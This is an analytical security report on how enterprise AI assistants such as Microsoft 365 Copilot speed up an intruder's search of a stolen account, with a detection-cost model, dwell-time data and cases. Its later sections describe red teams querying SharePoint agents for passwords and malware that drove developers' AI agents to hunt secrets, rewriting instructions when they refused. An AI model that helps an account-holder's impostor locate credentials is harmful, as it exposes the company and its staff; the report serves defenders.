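# Enterprise AI Search and Attacker Reconnaissance: Costs, Evidence and Safer Defaults

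## How enterprise assistants search company data, and what intruders look for

An enterprise assistant is an AI system that answers employees' questions from the company's own data, such as email, files, chats and business systems. The employee types a question in ordinary language, and the assistant searches that data, writes an answer and links to the files it used. It relies on retrieval, which means finding relevant passages in stored data and giving them to the model before it answers. Retrieval lets the model answer questions about information that was neither in its training nor pasted in by the user, such as the terms of a contract a colleague signed recently.

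An intruder who takes over an account can also use its AI assistant. According to Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, a guide for Microsoft 365 Copilot administrators, a single compromised account gives the intruder "AI-assisted reconnaissance across every document that account can reach". How much this helps the intruder depends on how the search works.

### One question, from sign-in to answer

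Suppose a company is moving its head office. Management has given the move the internal code name Heron so that the landlord won't find out. An employee who joined the purchasing team last month has never heard the name. She asks the assistant which removal firm the company chose and why.

An employee has to sign in before she can ask the assistant anything. Microsoft explains in its description of Copilot's architecture that the sign-in rules for the rest of Microsoft 365 also cover Copilot. They include multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, and conditional access, which lets a company block, for example, devices that fail its security policy. These checks mostly happen at sign-in. Once a session is open, a question typed by somebody else in that session looks the same as hers. Criminals already have mature phishing kits for stealing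 session tokens, the small pieces of data that keep a browser signed in, according to Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026). Varonis sells software that tightens file permissions, so it has a commercial interest in this warning.

Before sending her question to the language model, Copilot searches the company's data through Microsoft Graph, the layer that gives Microsoft 365 services access to a company's mail, files and chats, along with records of who works with whom. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The search uses an index that Microsoft builds in advance, because rereading every file for each question would be impractical. Copilot adds the passages it finds to her question and sends both to the model, which writes an answer. Copilot then consults Graph and the index again, in a step that Microsoft describes only as post-processing, and shows her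 a few sentences with links to the source files. The exchange stays in her chat history, where she can reread or delete it.

The model receives only the company data that the search step selects, so most security questions about these products are about what the search index covers and who may see which results.

One part of Microsoft's index spans the whole organisation and holds the text of Word documents, presentations, PDFs, notebooks and web pages on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared document sites. Another part covers each user's mailbox and the documents she works with. The index leaves out shared mailboxes and mail archives, so the assistant does not search quite everything an account can open. A company can also add connectors, which let the assistant search other systems, such as a chat or ticketing service.

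Since the main index spans the organisation, it contains passages that the purchasing employee has no right to see, such as board minutes. Before search results reach the model, permission trimming removes any that the person asking isn't allowed to open. This protects the data only if the filter works and the permissions it relies on are sensible.

### Searching by word and searching by meaning

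An ordinary keyword search looks for the words the user typed. If the files on the office move refer to "Heron logistics" and "the Heron vendor", a search for "removal firm" may well miss them. The new employee would first have to learn the name from a colleague.

Search by meaning avoids this problem. Software converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A paragraph about hiring a contractor to move desks and servers to the new building is close to a question about removal firms, even if the two share almost no words. Microsoft gives the example of a user looking for an email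 in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers words with similar meanings, such as "elated", "excited" and "amazed", so the user does not have to remember the colleague's wording.

Copilot runs keyword and semantic search together. Keyword search remains better for finding an invoice number or an exact file name. Microsoft also ranks results by signals about the user and her close colleagues, so a payroll clerk's account presumably tends to show payroll material first, even when an intruder is using it.

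This is convenient for the purchasing employee, who learns the name of the removal firm and also the word Heron, which she can use in her next question. An intruder knows about as little as a new employee and has no colleagues to ask. Varonis describes brokers who sell stolen corporate accounts through listings that give the victim's industry, its revenue and the type of access on offer. The buyer knows roughly what the company does but nothing about its project names, its acronyms or where people keep things.

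This lack of insider knowledge slows professional attackers. In *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, Barradell-Johns (2025) describes his work for the British firm Pen Test Partners on red teams, which are authorised to attack organisations to find their weaknesses. He names the lack of insider knowledge, particularly of internal project names, as one of the main drawbacks of searching SharePoint by hand. The site often holds what the testers need, but they do not know what to search for. An assistant helped them work that out, explained internal jargon, and linked to the files it had used. His account draws on his own engagements and gives no timings, but the mechanism he describes is what one would expect from search by meaning.

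### No new access, but much easier access

Copilot answers with the permissions of the signed-in user. Microsoft says it will not use a document that the user cannot open. The obvious defence of the product is that an intruder with the user's account could have opened the same files by hand, so Copilot exposes nothing new.

The assistant does not give an account new permissions, but it reduces the effort of finding what the account can already open. An account's reach is everything it can open, whether or not its owner ever has, and in a large company most people have only a dim idea of their own. Few employees look through sites unrelated to their work, and an intruder who does so without an assistant has to guess where to start. Varonis gives the example of a board presentation three levels down in a SharePoint site, which an attacker with conventional tools might never have come across.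 Microsoft acknowledges in its guide for administrators that Copilot does not elevate access but makes existing access far more visible and efficient. The difficulty of finding such files had protected them, though nobody designed it as a security control, and the assistant removes it for staff and intruders alike.

An assistant usually works with the user's own permissions, but companies can also build custom agents with their own instructions and data. What a user can learn from a custom agent depends on what its builder put in. Barradell-Johns warns that an agent given old documentation might reveal passwords in it. Other agents can search less than the user's account can reach. When a company licenses Copilot, each SharePoint site by default gets an agent that answers questions about that site alone, and Barradell-Johns found that organisations often didn't know these agents existed.

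### What an intruder wants after getting in

Intrusions tend to run in stages. The intruder gets in, often with a stolen password or session, then searches for valuable data, credentials and routes to other systems. This search is called post-compromise reconnaissance. The intruder then moves to one or more other systems and finally carries out the aim of the attack, such as copying data to sell, encrypting servers for a ransom or diverting a payment. Real intrusions loop back and skip steps, but they roughly follow this order.

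Defenders measure two of the intervals in an intrusion. Breakout time runs from the intruder's entry to their first move to another system, and dwell time runs from entry to detection. An assistant mainly affects reconnaissance. If it shortens that stage, it may also shorten breakout time, leaving defenders less time to notice the intruder while the damage is still confined to one account.

Credentials are the most useful find because they can give an intruder access beyond the compromised account's permissions. Permission trimming limits which documents the assistant shows, but not what someone does with a password in one of them. A junior employee's account may have no rights on the finance system, but if it can open a spreadsheet containing that system's password, an intruder using the account can find the password and log in.

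Intruders also look for documentation of the network. Barradell-Johns lists internal wikis that explain how parts of the organisation work, server names, how-to guides, and old security test reports, which can point to unfixed weaknesses. Staff wrote this material to help colleagues find their way around, and it helps intruders in the same way.

Intruders also look for data that is worth money in itself. Varonis lists financial reports, legal correspondence, personnel files and customers' payment details. Intruders can sell some of this data and use some for extortion. Some also helps fraudsters write convincing payment requests, because a message that cites the right invoice and the right manager is hard to doubt.

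Shared document sites collect all of these, often without anyone deciding to publish them. When colleagues share files in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings product, SharePoint automatically creates a site for them. People also take short cuts, such as saving a password in a shared folder because the team needs it. Barradell-Johns reports that his firm's red teams regularly find spreadsheets of passwords, exported email and private keys on SharePoint, often with permissions loose enough for an ordinary account to open them.

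### Oversharing

Loose permissions of this kind are called oversharing, which means giving more people access to data than need it for their work. It rarely involves misconduct.

In the invented company, the facilities manager sensibly opened the Heron folder to all staff in spring so that everyone could look at the seating plan. The project team kept using it for the next few months, and by the time the company had moved, the folder also held the signed lease, a spreadsheet of home addresses from a commuting survey, and a note with the administrator password for the new door-badge system. Nobody closed the folder afterwards, because that was no one's job and nothing showed that it was still open to all staff.

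For a year or two this does no visible harm. Hardly anybody remembers the folder, and someone browsing would have to guess that a bird's name had something to do with the building's doors. Once the company installs an assistant, any employee, or anyone using an employee's account, can bring up the note by asking an ordinary question about door badges. Microsoft's guide describes a similar case, in which somebody had shared a site containing sensitive personnel documents with "Everyone except external users". The site might go unnoticed as long as people had to navigate to it themselves.

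How the manager shared the folder affects what the assistant will find, and administrators could easily miss this. If he changed the site's permissions to admit all staff, its files come up for everyone who asks a relevant question. If he sent a link that works for the whole company, Microsoft says this does not add the content to the organisation-wide index. The content enters a person's own index only when that person follows the link. An audit that only counts who could open a file will not show this difference.

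### The main products and their adoption

Microsoft 365 Copilot has the most detailed public figures. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, up from 20 million a quarter earlier and 15 million the quarter before that. *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026), from the independent trade blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, estimates that there were 464 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in total, which would give Copilot a share of about 6.5%. It also cautions that large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, which inflates the July figure. By the end of October, the total number of paid Microsoft 365 seats had grown to 470 million (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*).

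Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot in October. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company instead said daily users had risen nearly 50% from the previous quarter and more than fivefold from a year earlier. Seats are the better measure here, because anyone who steals an employee's account gets access to the assistant even if the employee never uses it.

The 6.5% share is an average, and it understates the risk at organisations that have bought Copilot for most of their staff. NHS England is rolling it out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Volkswagen plans to give it to more than 330,000 employees, according to Microsoft's October earnings call (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). An intruder who steals an account more or less at random will probably get an assistant with it in organisations like these, but probably not at a company that has bought a few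 hundred licences.

ChatGPT is the main rival with published numbers, though they are a year old. In November 2025 OpenAI counted more than 7 million seats of ChatGPT for Work, its version for companies, up 40% in two months. It had by then added company knowledge, a feature that answers questions from Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive, GitHub and other tools at once. This would save an intruder from searching each system separately. Google sells to the same market, and *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced its Gemini agent for workplaces in October 2026.

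These products are also starting to do more than answer single questions. In June 2026 Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available. It carries out multi-step tasks using a company's data. An intruder who steals an account may increasingly also get a tool that can run a series of searches by itself.

### The decision

Someone in each of these companies has to decide the retrieval scope, which is the data the assistant may search for a given user. Microsoft builds the organisation-wide index automatically for every Copilot customer, and nobody can turn off the search by meaning. Unless the company narrows the scope, it covers nearly everything the user's account can reach, including the Heron folder.

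Varonis, which sells permission repair, argues that companies should fix their permissions because turning Copilot off would not solve the main problem. Microsoft also recommends the repair, but warns that oversharing returns as people create files and join groups, so the work has to continue. Limiting what the assistant can search takes effect sooner. An administrator can keep a SharePoint site out of the index, but the same setting removes it from ordinary search, and Microsoft advises using it only for sensitive material such as payroll. Hiding the Heron folder this way would make the door password harder to find, but would also keep the new employee in purchasing from finding her removal firm. The person in charge has to decide how much company data the assistant should search by default before anyone has checked who can open what.

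## Estimating how much an assistant lowers the cost of an intruder's search

The person choosing that default needs a rough idea of how much effort the assistant saves an intruder, which depends on what the intruder would have done without it. Someone with a stolen account can already manually browse everything the account can open, or copy it all and go through it later on their own computers. The assistant saves a lot of effort compared with browsing, but much less compared with copying.

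An intruder's search takes time inside the victim's systems, labour for each victim, and skill, which here mostly means knowing what to look for. It also risks detection. These four overlap, since a slower search takes more labour and gives the victim longer to notice, but the assistant doesn't reduce them all by the same amount.

### The four costs

Suppose a criminal buys access to a purchasing clerk's account at the company that is moving its head office, and wants to find passwords and documents worth selling. Without the assistant, the criminal opens one site after another, guesses which folders matter and skims many irrelevant files. Say this takes ten hours, and half an hour with the assistant. Both durations are invented, because neither Varonis nor Barradell-Johns gives timings.

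The assistant saves time only on finding things. The intruder still has to read the results, check that the summary matches the file, try the password and copy out the data. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), from the incident-response arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42, gives a median of two days from entry to confirmed data theft in its 2025 cases. If ten of those 48 hours went on searching, cutting the search to half an hour would shorten the intrusion by about a fifth.

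An intruder uses both general skill and local knowledge. An experienced criminal knows that at any company an old security test report is worth more than the minutes of the social committee. Local knowledge consists of names like Heron, and search by meaning makes most of it unnecessary. The assistant also reduces the need for general skill, because an intruder can ask it what a document is for. Unit 42 warns that an intruder with stolen credentials can ask an internal assistant for integration guides, administrators' manuals and network maps, and so make fewer mistakes. It also mentions an insider who used their company's assistant to attack systems they probably could not have handled as well alone. A novice still has to recognise a valuable document, but the assistant lets less skilled people, who cost less to hire, do more of the work.

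Labour per victim is the search time multiplied by its cost per hour. The assistant probably matters most here, because labour determines how many stolen accounts are worth searching.

The risk that the victim notices depends on how long the intruder is active and how much attention the activity attracts. A half-hour search gives the victim less time, but it is less clear whether it also attracts less attention per minute. Varonis argues that browsing leaves a record for every folder opened and every document previewed, while Copilot reduces dozens of these records to a few queries, which older monitoring rules may miss. That is plausible, although Varonis sells monitoring and so has an interest in the claim. The queries also leave traces, and a company that monitors them may find an unusual question easier to spot than unusual browsing.

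### How much safer a quick search is

A simple model puts numbers on the risk. Assume that the victim is equally likely to detect the intruder at every moment. Let m be the median time to detection, so that half of all intruders are still undetected after m hours. Since no moment is riskier than any other, those who remain are in the same position as someone who has just arrived. Half of them last another m hours, which leaves a quarter after 2m and an eighth after 3m. For a search of length t, the chance of finishing undetected is

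P = 2^(−t/m)

This is the curve of radioactive decay, with m as the half-life.

At a company where m is 14 days (336 hours), the ten-hour search finishes undetected 98% of the time and the half-hour search 99.9% of the time, so the assistant makes an intruder almost no safer. At a company where m is 4 hours, the ten-hour search lasts 2.5 half-lives and finishes undetected 18% of the time, compared with 92% for the half-hour search.

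Speed therefore matters most against quick defenders. A company that catches half its intruders within four hours is well protected against slow searches, but an assistant that searches everything removes much of that protection. With these two search lengths, the intruder's gain peaks at about 81 percentage points, when m is a little over two hours. Against still faster defenders the gain shrinks because the quick search also starts to fail, succeeding only one time in eight at a median of ten minutes.

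The intruder keeps most of the gain even if using the assistant is fairly conspicuous. If each minute with it were three times as likely to give them away as a minute of browsing, the half-hour search would be as risky as an hour and a half of browsing, and it would still succeed 77% of the time against the four-hour defender. Using the assistant would have to be twenty times as conspicuous as browsing to cancel the advantage.

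However, the gain disappears if the intruder has a lot of other work to do inside the network. Someone who needs another 38 hours there, bringing the total to Unit 42's two-day median, has about a one in 700 chance of lasting that long against the four-hour defender, however quickly they search. Faster search helps intruders who only want what the account can already open and can leave once they have it.

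### Accounts that become worth searching

An intruder's time can be priced in the same way, again with invented numbers. At $50 an hour, the ten-hour search costs $500 and the half-hour search costs $25. If an account is expected to yield $100, searching it by hand loses the intruder $400, while searching it with the assistant earns $75, so the account becomes worth searching.

An expected yield of $100 per account can come from one valuable account among many. Suppose an intruder has a hundred stolen accounts, one of which leads to something worth $10,000, but can't tell which. Searching them all would cost $50,000 by hand but only $2,500 with the assistant, leaving a profit of $7,500. Without an assistant, a sensible criminal would search only a few promising accounts, probably those of senior people at rich companies. Small firms and junior staff have had some protection because their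 accounts were not worth the time to search, and the assistant weakens it.

Some of the profit may go to whoever sells the account. Varonis expects sellers to start charging more for accounts that come with Copilot, if they aren't doing so already, but gives no prices. In the invented example, a buyer would pay up to $75 for the account with an assistant and nothing for it without one.

Detection also raises the amount an account must yield for a search to pay off. Against the four-hour defender, only 18% of ten-hour searches succeed, so the threshold for searching by hand is about $2,800. Most accounts are not worth that effort. (The $2,800 is on the high side because an intruder caught early stops work and saves the remaining wages.) With the assistant, the threshold is about $27, compared with $25 if nobody were watching.

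The $500 baseline is also falling because criminals can use their own AI agents to do the browsing. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who says that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. An intruder with a capable agent pays little for ten hours of browsing, so the victim's assistant saves them less labour. However, Rapid7, another security vendor, reports that people still run most of the attacks it tracks and that criminals' use of AI agents lags behind what the technology can do.

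### Copying everything instead

Many intruders copy whatever the account can open instead of browsing it, then search the copy on their own machines, where the victim can't watch them. With a language model and an index of their own, they can get the same search by meaning that the assistant would have given them.

Copying can be fast. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that took over an account and stole data from cloud applications in under five minutes, without moving to any other system. Criminals are also getting help reading what they steal. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the British security vendor Sophos, mentions an underground service that advertises machine learning to sort stolen data. It also describes a ransomware gang that produced a detailed analysis of a victim's stolen files during negotiations, covering personal data and legal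 risks. Sophos strongly suspects that an AI system wrote the analysis.

Suppose that copying everything the purchasing clerk can open takes two hours, and that starting the copy and later querying it together take an hour of the intruder's attention. Like the earlier numbers, these are invented.

| | Browsing by hand | Copying everything | Using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the victim's systems | 10 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
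| Labour at $50 an hour | $500 | $50 | $25 |
| Chance undetected, m = 14 days | 98% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Chance undetected, m = 4 hours | 18% | 71% | 92% |

The assistant saves the intruder $475 compared with browsing and $25 compared with copying, which already made the account with the $100 expected yield worth attacking. The remaining difference between the assistant and copying is mostly in the risk of detection. The table probably understates that risk for copying, because a sudden transfer of an entire document library is one of the easier events to set an alert for. If copying attracts four times as much attention per hour as browsing, the chance of escaping the four-hour defender falls from 71% to 25%.

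The assistant also answers while the session is still open, so the intruder can use a password it finds before anyone changes it. If the company has added connectors, one question covers systems that the intruder would otherwise have to copy separately. But an intruder who copies the files keeps them after the victim closes the account, and can search them again a year later with a better model. A copy can also include files that the assistant's index leaves out.

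An administrator might keep the payroll site out of the assistant's search while still letting any account that can open the site download all of it to an unfamiliar laptop. This closes the $25 route through the assistant but leaves the $50 download route open. The limit would stop a curious employee or an intruder who doesn't bother to copy the site, but no one else. It does much more at a company that blocks mass downloads, because an intruder there would have to browse by hand. Companies that already control downloads, and those that detect intruders quickly, therefore have the most to lose from letting the assistant search everything.

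### How long intruders really stay

The model requires a value for m, and several security companies publish figures that come close to measuring it. These companies all sell detection or response services, so they benefit from reporting short attack times. Their figures also measure different things.

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. Median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these two kinds of case. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groupings it observed in 2025, up from 8% a year earlier, while the share of financially motivated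 groups fell from 55% to 41%. The median can therefore rise even if no single kind of attacker is staying longer. Victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median dwell time was three days overall, two days for customers who pay Sophos to monitor their systems continuously, and five for organisations that called in its incident responders. Continuous monitoring may well explain much of that gap, though the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

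Here is what the model gives for these medians.

| Published median dwell time | Ten-hour search undetected | Half-hour search undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days (Mandiant, espionage) | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 14 days (Mandiant, all cases) | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5 days (Sophos, responders called in) | 94% | 99.7% |
| 2 days (Sophos, continuous monitoring) | 87% | 99.3% |

Even at two days, the shortest of these medians, the assistant improves the intruder's chances by only 13 percentage points. If the model is roughly right, then at a typical company in these samples the assistant helps an intruder mainly by reducing the skill and labour the search requires, and hardly makes the search safer. The defender in the example, who takes four hours, would be much faster than is typical in any of these groups.

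Other figures measure how fast attackers move. In Unit 42's cases, the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes in 2024, but the share that took under an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. The website summary of Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) attributes the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases" and leaves out the two-day median, so someone who reads only the summary could easily think an hour or so is normal.

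Breakout times are shorter still. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Columbus gives the earlier averages as 48 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2025 report and 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report. CrowdStrike introduced the measure but is moving away from it because its executives think the interval has become too short to be useful. They haven't settled on a replacement. Breakout time also can't capture an assistant's effect on an intruder who finds everything they want through one stolen account, because that intruder never moves to a second system.

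Criminals have also become faster at handing off access to a company's network. One group often breaks in and then passes the access to another, which carries out the main attack. Mandiant put the median time to this hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware or network tunnels during the break-in. The 22-second figure therefore reflects this preparation and doesn't measure how long an intruder needs to search a company.

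Against the four-hour defender in the model, an intruder who sits idle for eight hours has a 25% chance of still being there to start the search and a 23% chance of finishing it half an hour later. An intruder who starts at once has a 92% chance of finishing. Removing that wait helps the intruder nearly as much as the assistant does. These figures assume that the first group's presence is as easy to detect as an active search, which favors the defender, since a planted program that does nothing for eight hours may attract little attention.

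### Why these figures cannot show the assistant's effect

The data don't support the conclusion that the spread of enterprise assistants caused the fall in attack times.

Incident responders only see breaches that somebody discovered. If an intruder searches a mailbox through the assistant, takes two documents and is never detected, the case won't appear in Mandiant's or Sophos's medians. If assistants make quiet theft easier, the medians will therefore miss some of their effect. The medians also leave out the longest stays until someone discovers them.

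The figures also mix very different crimes. A North Korean IT worker wants to stay employed and a ransomware gang wants to finish over the weekend, so neither case is much help in understanding someone looking for a password in SharePoint. Sophos' customers are mostly small, while Unit 42 says its cases lean towards larger organisations with more mature security. The medians can also be cited selectively to support different arguments, since Mandiant's rose in 2025, while Sophos attributed its three-day median partly to faster attackers and partly to quicker defenders.

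Above all, none of these firms separates its times by whether the victim had an assistant or the intruder used one. That information would often be hard to get. Sophos warns in its AI security report that AI assistance does not show up in the records of many incidents, and that the true share of attacks using AI is probably higher than any vendor can prove.

Even a large effect would barely show in an industry-wide median for 2025, because only about 3% of paid Microsoft 365 seats included Copilot at the start of 2026. If criminals stole accounts at random, about 3% of intruders would have had Copilot. The median would hardly have moved even if all of them had used it and finished in a tenth of the time.

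The vendors attribute some of the speed-up to AI, but they mean the attackers' own tools. Unit 42 presents the drop from 285 to 72 minutes as a sign of AI use, alongside its own simulation in which an AI-assisted attack reached data theft in 25 minutes. Sophos looked at almost the same twelve months and found one verified use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The evidence for 2026 is stronger. *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), a news article on the company's latest annual security report, relays its finding that AI has cut the time needed for data theft, credential discovery and movement between systems from days to minutes. That finding covers attackers' use of AI in general, with no separate estimate for the assistants inside the companies they attack.

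### Is detection equally likely at every moment?

The model assumes that an intruder's chance of being detected stays constant over time, but the published data suggest otherwise. In Sophos' 661 cases, data theft came about 79 hours after the start of the attack and only 1.87 hours before detection. If the chance of detection were constant, the time an intruder had already gone undetected would make no difference. With a median time to detection of three days, intruders would then typically last another three days after the theft.

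So victims seem to notice intruders when they do something conspicuous, such as moving a lot of data or encrypting servers, and to miss much of what comes before. Some of these detections may be the ransom demand arriving. Either way, an intruder is less likely to be caught in an hour of searching than in an average hour, so the model overstates the risk of both searches. If the hourly risk while searching is a tenth of what the four-hour median implies, the ten-hour search succeeds 84% of the time and the half-hour search 99%, so the assistant adds 15 percentage points instead of 74. The lower the risk of detection during the search, the less the assistant helps the intruder avoid it. The assistant might still make the theft less conspicuous by letting the intruder take twenty files instead of the whole library.

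Ransomware distorts median dwell times in another way. Mandiant found that attackers themselves informed the victim in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. Dwell time ended in those cases because the attacker had finished, and the victim might otherwise have taken much longer to notice. Including these cases makes defenders look quicker than they are, and so makes the assistant's speed look more valuable than it is.

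Reality also differs from the model in ways that make speed more valuable. Attackers often work when fewer people are watching. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts happened outside the victim's business hours. A half-hour search fits between midnight and six in the morning, but a ten-hour search has to run into the working day or continue the next night, by which time the account owner may have changed the password.

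Using a single median detection time for different companies also understates how much an intruder gains from a faster search. If half of all victims have a median detection time of 4 hours and the other half have one of 122 days, the median for the whole group is about 29 hours. With that median, the formula gives the ten-hour search a 79% chance of success and the half-hour search 99%, a gain of 20 points. Calculating the two halves separately and averaging the results gives 59% and 96%, a gain of 37 points, because the quick defenders catch many of the slow searches before they finish. A company using the formula should enter its own detection time, preferably from a test, instead of an industry figure.

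These corrections have opposite effects, and the published data don't show which is larger. The labour estimate depends much less on them, which is another reason to think the claim that an intruder can search many accounts with little labour is the better-supported part of the argument.

An intruder can also keep searching after being detected. Columbus describes a September 2026 attack, carried out mostly by AI agents, on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. The institute detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, but took another 19 hours to mount its first response and nine more to contain the attack, partly because its volunteers had to meet in person. Those 28 hours are enough time for an intruder to finish either search.

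The model can include this delay as L, the number of hours the victim needs after detection to shut the intruder out. A search of t hours always finishes if t is less than L, and otherwise finishes with probability 2^(−(t−L)/m). With a median detection time of four hours and a two-hour delay, the ten-hour search succeeds 25% of the time and the half-hour search always succeeds. Detecting intruders sooner does little against a half-hour search unless the company can also close the account within minutes.

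## Checking the estimate against red-team tests and real intrusions

The hours and wages in the cost estimate are invented, and industry medians for dwell time can't replace them, so individual cases are the best check available. The ideal case would be a timed trial in which two equally skilled testers started from the same stolen account, one with the assistant and one without, but nobody seems to have published one.

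There are three kinds of evidence for checking the estimate, but unfortunately the cases least like the situation it covers are the best documented. Authorised testers have used clients' own assistants and written about what they found, which comes closest to that situation. Criminals have used AI tools they found on victims' computers, but those tools belonged to programmers and searched a single machine. Incident reports also describe intruders who searched company files without the victim's assistant, which helps to show what the assistant would replace.

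### Tests on a company's own assistant

One of the few public accounts of such a test is Barradell-Johns's May 2025 article on Pen Test Partners' red-team work. The agents that Microsoft builds into SharePoint sites helped his team find passwords and other secrets, old security test reports, explanations of how internal systems worked, the web addresses of useful applications, and the names of the servers that ran them.

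Everything on this list helps an intruder get further into the network. It includes no data to sell, such as contracts or payroll files, probably because a red team usually has to reach an agreed target and doesn't need to make money. The test therefore supports the claim that assistants help intruders find credentials and routes to other systems, but it provides little evidence about theft for resale.

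Barradell-Johns writes that the agents let his team search the sites of large organisations "in a short amount of time", and that this can greatly improve the chances of finding something useful. He gives no timings, number of engagements or comparison with a manual search, but the estimate depends on how much time the agents save. An account with an expected yield of $100 is worth searching only if the search costs less than $100, which at $50 an hour means less than two hours. The assistant would therefore have to make the hypothetical ten-hour search more than five times faster. His description is too vague to show whether the speedup is that large.

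The agents sometimes refused requests, and SharePoint's access restrictions sometimes blocked the testers, but neither reliably kept them from what they wanted.

The test probably understates how much an organisation-wide assistant would help an intruder. The built-in agents each cover a single site, so the testers still had to decide which site to ask about, a step the intruder could skip. But the testers were professionals who already knew which documents matter, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice would achieve. Pen Test Partners also sells this kind of testing, which gives it a reason to overstate the results, but none of its listed finds is surprising enough to need much discounting.

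In a reply on the Office 365 for IT Pros blog, *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* argues that the article revealed nothing new. It regards the stolen account as the real failure, and a likely sign of other weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without using Copilot. It recommends strong multifactor authentication and points out that Microsoft already supplies controls for hiding sensitive files and whole sites from Copilot.

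The argument about the stolen account correctly identifies where the breach began, but it doesn't affect the estimate, which covers only what happens after an account is stolen. It would matter more if multifactor authentication made such thefts rare, but in both Microsoft investigations described below, the intruders got past it by deceiving employees. The objection that controls exist is stronger, because a company that has hidden its sensitive sites from the assistant faces a smaller risk than the estimate implies. According to the blog itself, though, these controls are useless until someone turns them on.

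The blog agrees with the testers about speed. It says that Copilot "undoubtedly makes it much easier for attackers to search", and that an intruder who is good at using it can retrieve data faster than ever before. This carries some weight because it comes from a critic, but these are two informed opinions about the direction of the effect, and neither includes a measurement of its size.

### AI tools on the victim's own machines

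Some criminals have already used victims' own AI tools to search their computers. In his summary of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials. It checked infected computers for AI command-line tools, which programmers use to have a language model read and edit their files. It then used those tools to look for configuration files, which often contain passwords.

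The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, worked in a similar way. In August 2025 attackers put malicious versions of Nx and other packages into npm, the public library of JavaScript code. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), which dates the attack to mid-September, the malicious code searched each programmer's computer for secrets and used any AI agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon that it found there to help. The attackers stole thousands of developers' credentials. The descriptions are so alike that QUIETVAULT may well be the malware from the Nx attack, so it is safer to count them as one case.

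This case matters because criminals used victims' own AI as a search tool on a large scale. The tool was already installed and had the programmer's access to the machine, and an enterprise assistant is attractive to attackers for the same reasons.

The results were uneven, though. Okta interviewed Paul McCarty, a researcher at the security company Safety, who found at least four versions of the instructions given to the agents. The attackers kept rewriting the instructions because the agents sometimes refused and sometimes returned poor results. Okta doesn't say how many of the stolen credentials the agents found, or how many the rest of the malicious code would have found without them, so the thousands of stolen credentials can't all be attributed to AI.

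An attack on this scale can work even with unreliable tools. If the agent complies on one machine in five, malware that reaches a thousand machines still gets two hundred searches with almost no effort. An intruder with a single stolen account has only one assistant to query and must keep trying until it gives a useful answer.

The Nx case is weaker evidence of how much an assistant would find. A programmer's agent sees the files on one computer, which often include keys to cloud systems. An enterprise assistant searches documents from across the organisation, where passwords are probably rarer but there is much more information about the organisation itself.

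### Searching company files without the assistant

Intruders have managed without the assistant in well-documented attacks on Microsoft 365. In May 2026 Microsoft described an attack by a group it calls Storm-2949. The attackers persuaded employees to approve sign-in prompts, apparently by posing as IT support, and then took over their accounts. The victims included IT staff and senior managers, which suggests the group chose them deliberately.

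Soon after getting in, the group searched OneDrive and SharePoint for IT documents about remote access and the company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect to internal systems from outside. Microsoft thinks the group was looking for a way to get from the cloud accounts into the company's computers. An enterprise assistant answers questions about remote access well, but Microsoft doesn't mention the group using one.

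The group then copied files in bulk, once downloading thousands in a single action. It repeated the theft with every account it had taken over, probably because different people could open different folders. It then used the stolen accounts' administrative rights to attack the company's cloud systems, where it read dozens of stored secrets within four minutes and took data over several days.

An assistant would probably have made little difference to Storm-2949. The group found the remote-access documents soon after getting in, and it took everything else regardless of content. Most of its effort went into the cloud systems, where several attempts to reach the company's main application failed before one worked. An assistant that searches documents would have helped there only if somebody had written down the right password. The case supports the view that intruders without an assistant would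 realistically copy files in bulk instead, at least if they are organised enough to pick their victims. It also suggests that blocking bulk downloads would have hindered the group far more than limiting the assistant.

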